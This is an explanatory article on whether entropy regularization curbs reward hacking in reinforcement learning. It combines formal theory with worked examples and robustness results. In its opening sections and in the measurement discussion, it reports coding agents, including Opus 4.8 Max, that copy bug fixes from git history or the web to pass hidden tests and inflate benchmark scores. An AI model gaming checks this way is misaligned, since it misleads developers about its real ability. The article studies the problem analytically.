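# Does entropy regularization in reinforcement learning reduce exploitation of misspecified rewards?

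## What are entropy regularization and reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gets a high reward through behavior that its designers did not want. Entropy regularization gives the agent a bonus, on top of the reward, for keeping its choices random. Developers use the bonus mainly to keep agents exploring and to stabilize learning. It might also protect against reward hacking, because an agent that maximizes a flawed reward less fully might exploit the flaws less.

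### A coding agent that copies the answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a common way to build exercises for coding agents from public software projects. Developers pick a bug that has since been fixed, reset the project to the version just before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. The agent earns the reward if its code passes hidden tests. If the developers reset the project carelessly, its git history (the record of successive versions of the code) still contains later versions, and the agent can copy the fix from them.

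This happened at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, a training run gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of this type, and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the gain to fixes the agent found in the git history. In one task, the agent searched all recorded versions for the term "ensure_type", found the commit containing the fix, and printed it in full. *Maco-RL* (2026) documents the same behavior in both training and evaluation, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracks it during a reinforcement learning run on the model Qwen3-32B. Gui gave nine models hard bugs in a sandbox that held no copy of the fix, and nearly all of them still searched for one.

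The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. It is usually a probability distribution over actions, which for a language model are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The return of one attempt is the sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return. The proxy reward is the reward used in training, here a pass on the hidden tests. The true reward measures what the designers want and is not available during training.

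The designers want an agent that can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet. Copying a patch doesn't show that ability, even when the patch is correct, so correctness can't be the true reward here. A behavior like this one, with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, is an exploit.

### When two rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

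J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if moving from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The true reward is one point per clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen. If the robot always either cleans a given room or doesn't, this pair is unhackable, because any gain on the proxy adds at least one point to the true reward and neglecting the kitchen removes at most one, so the true reward cannot fall. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both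 rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) The proof works for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later ruled out.

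The theorem still applies when policies are required to be random. The policies that give every action some probability form an open region, as do the policies whose entropy stays above a floor set below the maximum. No regularizer can be expected to help for every pair of proxy and true rewards. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it is the same whether or not the proxy is flawed. Moving away from the proxy's maximum lowers the true reward if the two rewards are equal, but may raise it if the top-scoring behavior is an exploit.

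Skalse and colleagues' definition concerns what is possible, so a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. They stress this themselves and call the definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that policy produces. Average speed, for instance, is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Under this definition a regularizer could prevent hacking, because the definition depends on the policy that training produces, not on whether some bad pair of policies exists.

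### Entropy of what?

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. A 99/1 choice has 0.06 nats, and a choice made with certainty has zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so an agent that copies the fix 99% of the time has the same entropy, 0.06 nats, as one that does honest work 99% of the time.

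"Entropy" also refers to several quantities. Most entropy bonuses use action entropy, the uncertainty about the next action in a given situation, or about the next token. Trajectory entropy is the uncertainty about a whole attempt. State entropy measures how widely the agent's visits are spread over possible situations. Taricco (2026) observes in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can be random at every step and still stay in a small region. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a simulated manipulation task in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Agents trained with action entropy typically varied their movements around one dominant path, and an obstacle on that path could make them fail. Agents trained with state entropy often went around the obstacle.

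Another measure for language models, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. It doesn't always rise and fall with token entropy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), token entropy collapsed during training because most routine tokens became nearly certain, but semantic entropy stayed high. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports the reverse on question answering, where a self-distillation method ended with more token entropy than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, but less variety in what the answers did.

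Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give an exact way of sorting this out. Let Y be a complete attempt, R the verdict of an automatic checker (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and p the probability of acceptance. Then

H(Y) = H(R) + p · H(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p) · H(Y | R = 0).

The total entropy is the uncertainty about the verdict, plus the variety among accepted attempts and the variety among rejected ones, each weighted by how often that verdict occurs. Yu, Li and Wu further split the accepted attempts by whether the reasoning was valid, and the valid ones by strategy and then by wording. The same algebra works for any yes-or-no property that the attempt fully determines, including whether the agent copied the fix.

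A bonus on token entropy gives an agent the same credit for varying its wording as for varying its strategy, and varying the wording doesn't lower the proxy reward. For example, one agent might copy the fix every time but pick at random between two equally good words at twenty points in its comments and messages. Each pick adds 0.69 nats, so the agent has 13.9 nats of trajectory entropy and more than a million possible transcripts, and it cheats in all of them. A second agent might always use the same words but toss a fair coin to decide whether to copy the fix or repair the bug. It has only 0.69 nats of trajectory entropy, a twentieth as much, but it cheats half as often.

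### Objective, loss and sampling

Randomness can enter at three points. These are easy to confuse, partly because many authors also call the weight of the entropy bonus a "temperature."

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, entropy is part of the objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes it as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where sₜ is the situation at step t and α, the entropy coefficient, sets how much a nat of entropy is worth in units of reward. Setting α to zero gives back the ordinary objective. Future entropy counts toward the return here, so the agent gains by steering toward situations in which it can go on acting at random.

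Many algorithms instead add an entropy bonus to the loss, the quantity that each training update minimizes. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that the usual version counts only the entropy of the current step. This version makes the action probabilities more even in the current situation but does not reward reaching situations where entropy will be high later.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses a toy problem to show how much this can matter. An agent walks along a chain of five positions, losing 0.05 reward per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the last position. With α = 0.2, a fully random policy receives an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains a net 0.09 with each step and stops gaining when it finishes. Soft actor-critic, the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm, made hardly any progress with this fixed α. A variant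 that kept entropy in the policy update but removed it from the return learned the task well.

Sampling temperature, τ, is a setting of the sampler and does not appear in the objective. A language model assigns each token a raw score, or logit, z, and the sampler draws tokens with probability proportional to exp(z/τ). A 99/1 choice becomes roughly 91/9 at τ = 2 and 99.99/0.01 at τ = 0.5, with the model's weights unchanged. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes temperature at decoding time from regularization of the objective. During training, however, τ can affect what an agent learns, because the agent learns from attempts sampled at a chosen τ. At any value other than 1, those attempts come from a different policy than the one being updated, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows.

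The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π_ref is the average of log(π/π_ref) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favors actions that are rare under the reference. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy of π, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty that pulls the policy toward uniformly random actions. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses this equivalence. In language model training, the reference for a KL penalty is usually the model before reinforcement learning instead.

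### What more entropy might do

A developer training on a flawed reward might raise the entropy coefficient α to reduce exploitation, hoping that the agent will stop putting nearly all its probability on the top-scoring behavior and give some to the intended behavior.

Entropy regularization might spread exploitation across several methods instead of reducing it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined 731 attempts by the model Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the git history in 9%. A policy could vary among such methods without solving any more of the problems itself.

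Entropy regularization could also replace both exploits and the intended behavior with useless behavior. Yu, Zhang and Xu trained a simulated two-legged robot with soft actor-critic and found that, partway through training, it was doing the splits on the ground. The robot was not moving forward, but it had not fallen, so the episode continued and it kept receiving the entropy bonus.

Finally, randomness may help the agent find exploits, because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. In one run of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models trained against flawed AI judges, the model produced the exploitable kinds of answer only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. A more random policy might have tried them more often.

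Each possibility would leave a different mark on the measurements:

| If more entropy... | Proxy reward | Exploit rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers exploitation | falls | falls | rises |
| spreads exploitation over more exploits | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| brings useless behavior | falls | falls | flat or falling |
| helps training find exploits | rises | rises | falls |

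A fall in the proxy reward or the exploit rate can mean that regularization worked as hoped or that the policy's behavior became useless. Only the true reward distinguishes the two. Detecting whether the policy has spread to more exploits also requires counting distinct exploits. A newly found exploit raises the proxy reward, so it looks like progress, as it did at Poolside. The runs should differ only in α and include one with α = 0.

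*Which Loopholes Get Found?* defines the exploit rate as the share of outputs that follow a given exploit pattern, are wrong when checked against the correct answer, and still win the judge's approval. It measures the rise in this rate from the start of training, so that the judge's initial errors do not count as hacking. For coding, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, language model judges and a detector for edited test files. The judges worked very well on unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added little. Held-out tests cannot detect the use of a leaked fix, because the copied code is correct and passes them. Jain instead used an automated auditor to read the transcripts, and it found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Jain sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1%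 to 73.0%.

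## How does a Boltzmann policy divide probability between honest behavior and exploits?

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It picks one action a, receives the proxy reward r(a), and stops. For a language model, one action can be a whole answer. With an entropy bonus, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

F(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π).

Without the entropy bonus, the agent would always take the action with the highest proxy reward. The bonus makes the Boltzmann policy, π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/α), optimal instead, so every action gets some probability and actions with higher proxy reward get more.

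### Deriving the Boltzmann policy

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives this result for language model answers, and *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* does so for one-step choices in general. Let Z be the sum of exp(r(a)/α) over all actions, and let q(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z, which is the Boltzmann policy. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = α log q(a) + α log Z. Substituting this for r(a) in F, and writing the entropy out as −Σ π log π, gives

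F(π) = α log Z + α Σ π(a) log q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a) = α log Z − α KL(π‖q).

The term α log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the only maximizer.

The odds between two actions follow by division, since Z cancels:

π(a)/π(b) = exp((r(a) − r(b))/α).

An action that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely at α = 1, 7.4 times as likely at α = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that scaling the rewards and α by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so whether a value such as 0.5 is high or low depends on the size of the rewards.

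The odds also show that entropy never reverses a ranking. If an exploit outscores an honest answer, the exploit is more likely than that answer at every α. Honest behavior can still be more common overall, but only if there are more ways to be honest than to cheat. A class of n actions that all earn r has a total weight of

n · exp(r/α) = exp((r + α log n)/α),

so the class behaves like one action with a bonus of α log n. At α = 0.5, a class of ten actions gets a bonus of 1.15, and a class of 989 gets 3.45.

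### One exploit among a thousand answers

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers. Ten are honest, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The other 989 are useless and score 0 on both. At α = 0.5, the honest answers have a combined weight of 10 · e² = 73.9, the exploit has e⁴ = 54.6, and the useless answers have 989. Dividing each weight by the total, 1,117.5, gives the shares for α = 0.5 in the table. The right half of the table shows the same calculation for a question with 100 exploits and 890 useless answers.

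| α | Exploit (1) | Honest (10) | Useless (989) | Exploits (100) | Honest (10) | Useless (890) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 99.9995% | 0.0005% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 13.6% | 48% | 98.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 88.5% | 85% | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 96.6% | 45% | 1.6% | 54% |

When there is a single exploit, entropy regularization greatly reduces exploitation, but mainly by shifting probability to useless answers. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the exploit's probability by 62 percentage points, of which about 14 go to honest answers and 48 to useless ones. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the exploit's probability by another 33 points, but the probability of honest answers falls too.

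Because an honest answer has a true reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the average true reward equals the probability of an honest answer. It is close to zero at α = 0.1, rises as α increases, and then falls toward the 1% that an agent choosing at random would get.

The honest share peaks where the policy's average proxy reward, r̄, equals 1, the score of an honest answer. As 1/α increases, the probability of an action changes at the rate π(a) · (r(a) − r̄), so lowering α moves probability from actions that score below the average to actions that score above it. Lowering α therefore makes honest answers more common while the average is below 1 and rarer once it is above 1. In this example the average reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.29, where the honest share is 13.7% and the exploit and the useless answers take 43% each.

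A developer who chose α to maximize true reward would therefore accept three times as many exploits as honest answers. This happens because an exploit in this example does no more harm than a useless answer. If the exploit instead had a true reward of −1, the best α would be about 0.65. Exploits would then be rare, but the average true reward would be only 0.024, compared with 0.009 for random answers.

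As 1/α increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current policy, so it peaks where that covariance is zero. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this condition to tune a method that draws n answers from a language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward), where λ plays the role of 1/α. In one test, they had a small language model write 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring answers. With only the top 5% wrong, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer, once n reached about 50. In some runs with trained reward models, answers with higher proxy reward tended to have lower true reward throughout, and the best choice was λ = 0, which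 ignores the proxy.

Finding the peak requires some measurements of the true reward, and Khalaf and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their method. The proxy reward gives no hint of where the peak is, because it never rises with α. Pitis proves this by comparing the best policies for a small coefficient α₁ and a larger one α₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own coefficient:

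J₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + α₁H₂ and J₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + α₂H₁,

where J is average proxy reward and H is entropy. Adding the two inequalities gives H₂ ≥ H₁, and the inequality for α₁ then gives J₁ ≥ J₂. The same argument covers decisions with many steps. It concerns policies that are exactly optimal for their α, and actual training may stop short of those.

### When there are many exploits

In the right half of the table, exploits get 85% of the probability at α = 0.5, but no single exploit gets more than 0.85%. The policy therefore looks varied, and an observer tracking any one exploit would consider it rare. In this case, entropy spreads probability across exploits without reducing their total much.

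The two cases can have the same policy entropy. With 100 exploits at α = 0.1, the entropy is 4.6 nats and the policy chooses an exploit practically every time. With one exploit at α = 0.3, the entropy is also 4.6 nats, but the policy chooses the exploit 38% of the time.

The general condition compares reward gaps with the sizes of the classes. Let nₑ, nₕ and nᵤ be the numbers of exploits, honest answers and useless answers, and let rₑ, rₕ and rᵤ be their proxy rewards. Exploits are more common than honest answers when

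rₑ − rₕ > α log(nₕ/nₑ),

and more common than useless answers when

rₑ − rᵤ > α log(nᵤ/nₑ).

With one exploit, these conditions hold for α below 0.43 and 0.29 respectively. With 100 exploits, exploits outnumber honest answers and receive more total probability than them at every α. They also receive more than useless answers until α reaches 0.91. Raising α still lowers the total share of the top-scoring class, but honest answers gain little, peaking at 1.65% compared with the 1% they would get by chance. An exploit that scores below the policy's average can also become more common as α rises, for the same reason that honest answers can.

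Entropy works well when honest answers are numerous. If the proxy rewards are evenly spaced, as in these examples, the highest honest share that any α can achieve is

nₕ / (nₕ + 2√(nₑnᵤ)).

With 100 honest answers, one exploit and 899 useless answers, this comes to 62%, with about 19% each for the exploit and the useless answers. To be honest at least half of the time, the policy needs at least 2√(nₑnᵤ) honest answers. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because almost all possible token strings are gibberish, so nᵤ is enormous. A penalty for distance from a reference policy replaces these raw counts with the reference policy's probabilities, as a later section explains.

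### What counts as a separate action

The bonus α log n depends on how one counts actions. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one different answer 9%. It treats every string as an independent option, so an idea with more wordings gets more probability. Pitis discusses a remedy from economics, the nested logit model, which groups similar answers, chooses a group, and then chooses an answer within it. Near-duplicates then mostly take probability from each other.

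In tasks with several steps, different sequences of actions can lead to the same result. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) recounts an earlier claim that maximum-entropy RL reaches an outcome with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward times the number of paths to it. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes generative flow networks, a family of models whose training removes this bias toward outcomes with many paths. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) instead propose rewarding the entropy of the next state rather than the entropy of the action, so that having several actions with the same effect earns no extra reward.

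The number of paths could matter for a coding agent that can copy a fix from the project's history. Many sequences of commands will find and print the old commit, and each counts as a separate path to the same exploit. Apart from any difference in proxy reward, the entropy bonus favors whichever approach can be carried out in more ways, copying the fix or repairing the code honestly.

With continuous actions, the width of a range of actions takes the place of the number of actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a two-step example in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative number at the first step leads to a good situation, and a positive number leads to a bad one. In the good situation, actions within a band of width 0.2 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad situation, every action loses 1 point. At α =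 1, ignoring a slight discount, the good situation is worth 1 + log 0.2 ≈ −0.61 to a maximum-entropy agent, and the bad one is worth −1 + log 2 ≈ −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the bad situation, because it can act at random there without losing more than 1 point.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft actor-critic settled on the wrong half of the range, while PPO, a standard algorithm outside the maximum-entropy family, learned the right one. The reward in this example is correct, so the failure comes from entropy alone. They also prove that adding such branching situations to any problem with continuous actions can turn the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen point into any other policy, without changing the ordinary best policy.

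### Lowering α in small decision problems

The thousand-answer example uses invented numbers to show that true reward can peak at an intermediate α. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens across a large set of small decision problems. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

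They used four kinds of problem:

- grids of 2×2 to 14×14 squares that the agent walks across,
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where the agent can slip and fall,
- problems with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them,
- tree-shaped problems, in which each action leads down one of two branches.

For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, set a random portion of the values to zero, and used one function as the true reward. Each run had ten proxies, which were weighted averages of the two functions and ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. They also varied the discount factor and the portion of zeros. These problems are small enough to solve almost exactly, so the results do not depend on chance variation in training.

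Karwowski and colleagues computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of α, using two methods. The first found the maximum-entropy policy for the whole attempt. The second found a Boltzmann policy based on the optimal values. It scores each action by the proxy return that would follow if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, then applies the exponential formula to these scores, which include no reward for future entropy. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, this Boltzmann policy would favor the good situation by about seven to one. In the problems Karwowski and colleagues studied, however, the two methods gave similar results.

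The experiment produced 30,400 data points across both methods. In 19.3% of them, the true reward was higher at some intermediate α than at the lowest α, so it eventually dropped as the policy became less random. In the other 80.7%, the least random policy earned at least as much true reward as any other, so raising α as a precaution would have either made no difference or lowered the true reward.

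Most of the drops were also small. In follow-up runs on random decision problems, the average drop was typically no more than about 3% of the distance between the worst and best possible policies, counting cases with no drop as zero. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no clear difference.

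These percentages describe random rewards, so none of the proxies has a loophole that a designer planted or overlooked, such as a readable git history. Many proxies were also close to the true reward because of how the experimenters mixed the rewards. The 19.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often entropy would help with a reward that an agent is known to exploit. The results do show that overoptimization can occur without any obvious exploit, and that an imperfect proxy is often safe to maximize fully.

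### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. For any policy, let η(s,a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which measures how often the agent takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. The return is J(π) = Σ η(s,a) R(s,a), so it is a linear function of these visit frequencies, even though it can be a complicated function of the policy's probabilities.

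The possible visit frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners, where the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so the proxy reaches its maximum at a corner and the true reward also does, possibly at a different one. A fully random policy lies in the interior. As α falls, the policy moves from the interior toward the proxy's best corner.

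In the interior of the polytope, moving in the proxy's direction raises the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. Eventually some action's probability reaches zero, so the path meets a face of the polytope and has to turn. It then follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward. Each new face forces another turn, which may also lower the true reward. The gain in proxy reward per unit of distance shrinks along the path, which makes a drop in true reward more likely at later turns.

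This also explains why a slightly wrong proxy often does no harm. In an example with two states and two actions, training ends at the same corner as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward doesn't exceed a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the path turns the other way when it reaches the edge and ends at a different corner.

In the thousand-answer example, the polytope has 1,000 corners, one for each policy that always gives the same answer. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is only about 32 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 when the agent picks answers uniformly at random. Yet the proxy's best corner is the exploit, where the true reward is zero. Under the Boltzmann policy, the correlation falls to zero at α ≈ 0.29 and reaches −0.99 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the only common alternative to the exploit is an honest answer, which has a lower proxy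 reward and a higher true reward.

A similar point came up in the discussion of a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One commenter objected that the geometric account concerns proxies that approximate the true reward, while in the standard real-world cases the proxy stops being even roughly right in some circumstances. The commenter's example was a bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The reply was that the angle weighs all situations and actions equally, so two rewards can be far apart by this measure even if they seem close for the behavior people usually see. That answers the mathematical objection, but a developer normally sees only the usual behavior and would underestimate the angle.

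Entropy regularization is also only one path from random behavior to the policy that maximizes the proxy. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, does much better in the thousand-answer example. It lowers the probabilities of all the useless answers at the same rate until they reach zero together. The honest answers then have 83% of the probability and the exploit has 17%, and the path turns toward the exploit only after that point. The Boltzmann policy never gives honest answers more than 13.7%, because the exploit's probability grows much faster than any honest answer's while useless answers are still common. Karwowski and colleagues use entropy-regularized policies to approximate steepest ascent. Their problems have at most five actions per situation, and the approximation can be poor when there are a thousand.

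### Stopping before the drop

The geometric account leads to a rule for early stopping. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop once the gain in proxy reward, per unit of distance moved in the polytope, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured within the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, below this rate, the next step would lower the return for at least one possible true reward within the angle θ. Above it, the step is safe for all of them. (The next section covers other worst-case guarantees.)

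The rule prevented the drop in every one of the same decision problems, but the average loss of true reward was about 10% in the random decision problems, 20% in the trees, 30% to 40% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward would fall, even though most candidates, probably including the actual one, would still be rising. The loss was smaller where the drop would have been larger. A line fitted through the cases with a drop suggests that stopping early is worthwhile only when the drop would exceed about a fifth of the range from worst to best policy, although individual cases varied widely.

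The rule can prevent a drop in true reward and still allow exploitation. In the thousand-answer example, if the developer knows the angle exactly and lowers α step by step, the rule stops at the peak of true reward, α ≈ 0.29, where the agent gives the exploit 43% of the time. If training instead follows the path of steepest ascent, the same rule stops when 83% of answers are honest.

The rule's guarantee holds only if the actual angle is no larger than the bound θ. Otherwise, the result can be as bad as maximizing the proxy without any safeguard. Commenters on the blog post asked how anyone would obtain such a bound, and one suspected that the rule would usually stop too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy rewards moving right, the first improvements also make the character more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule might stop before the character learns to jump. Another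 commenter replied that a bound on the angle excludes true rewards as perverse as falling into pits, but agreed that finding the bound is an open question. Another concern was that policies are still quite random when training stops this early, so a good average could hide bad individual attempts. One commenter also doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent in a polytope closely enough for the results to carry over.

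## What does theory guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule protects the true reward only if the developer can bound the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Maximum-entropy RL also has a worst-case guarantee, and training for it requires no such bound. Maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing reward against an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then changes the reward function within certain limits. A policy that scores well against this adversary scores at least as well under every other reward function within those limits. If the true reward is within them, the agent has some protection against errors in its proxy.

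### Entropy as a game against an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved this equivalence for reinforcement learning. The proof rests on one fact about entropy. The average of −log q(a), over actions drawn from π, is smallest when the distribution q equals π, and that smallest value is the entropy of π. For a single choice with α = 1, this gives

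Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) [r(a) − log q(a)].

The left side is the usual objective. On the right, an adversary picks q, and the agent receives r(a) − log q(a) instead of r(a). Statisticians had already proved a similar result for prediction problems, and Eysenbach and Levine extended it to multi-step tasks.

Their example has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The Boltzmann policy at α = 1 takes the better action 73% of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58 nats, which sum to 2.31. The adversary minimizes the agent's reward by setting q equal to the policy, and the agent then receives 2.31 for either action. An agent that always took the better action would get 2 in its worst case, so the Boltzmann policy has the better guarantee.

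However, the guarantee does not cover the original reward function. Since −log q(a) is never negative, the adversary can only add to the rewards. Under the original rewards, the random policy averages 1.73, less than its supposed worst case of 2.31.

Eysenbach and Levine gave another argument for random policies, based on uncertainty about the task. A doctor who doesn't know which illness a patient has will try one treatment after another until something works. If p is the probability that a given treatment is the right one, the doctor minimizes the expected number of visits by choosing each treatment with probability proportional to √p. Maximum-entropy RL with a reward of ½ log p produces this policy. The argument depends on the agent learning that it has failed and trying again. A coding agent that copies a leaked fix passes the tests the first time, so nothing prompts a second attempt.

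### How later papers changed the theorem

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restated the limits on the adversary as a budget. The adversary may choose any reward function r′ that keeps a total within the budget. That total is the log of the sum of exp(r − r′) over actions, averaged over the states the policy visits and added up over the steps. The budget prevents the adversary from lowering rewards too far. Eysenbach and Levine name handling misspecified rewards as a practical use for the theorem, but they also say that maximum-entropy RL is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

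Most of Eysenbach and Levine's paper concerns changes in the environment's dynamics, or how it responds to the agent's actions. Their theorem guarantees that an agent will do well on a reward r under such changes only if it is trained on a different, pessimistic reward. This is the logarithm of r, divided by the number of steps, plus a term for how unpredictable the next situation is. The original reward must be positive, and computing the extra term may take a good model of the environment. They prove that the adversary's budget for changing the dynamics is at least the policy's entropy, summed over all steps. This lower bound guarantees almost no robustness for a policy whose entropy has collapsed, and Eysenbach and Levine conclude that robustness requires relatively large entropy coefficients. In one simulated task, agents trained with different coefficients pushed a puck to a goal, and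 the experimenters displaced the puck partway through. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with larger displacements.

Ashlag and colleagues later proved that no entropy regularizer can exactly solve a problem with uncertain dynamics. They also showed that entropy can make an agent's worst outcomes arbitrarily worse, even though it protects the agent's average outcome against changes in the reward.

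Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, generalized the equivalence to any concave function of the agent's visit frequencies. This covers many regularizers besides entropy, and also imitation learning, in which the agent copies an expert. (Their brief simulations belong with the experiments in the next section.) The adversary in their version can make any change to the reward but pays a price for it. For soft actor-critic, the price of changing r to r′ is

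α (E_U[exp((r − r′)/α)] − 1),

where E_U is the average over uniformly random actions, taken in whichever situation makes the price highest. The exponential makes large reductions very expensive when α is small. In the thousand-answer example with one exploit, taking away the exploit's undeserved 2 points costs the adversary 0.027 points at α = 0.5 and about 48,500 points at α = 0.1. Training at α = 0.1 therefore does nothing to prepare the agent for such a change, although this is exactly how the true reward differs from the proxy.

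Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. For soft actor-critic, this result is weaker than it sounds, because their derivation implies that every policy earns the same return under the worst-case reward and is therefore optimal for it.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start from a set of possible reward errors and derive the penalty that protects against them. If the vector of rewards in a given state could be off by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, the penalty is ρ times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√n for a uniform one over n actions, so this penalty favors randomness, as an entropy bonus does. A developer with a definite idea of the likely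 errors could derive a penalty to fit them, and training would take about as long as with any other regularizer. They also show that a penalty on the policy alone protects only against errors in the reward, and that uncertain dynamics require a further penalty that depends on the value function.

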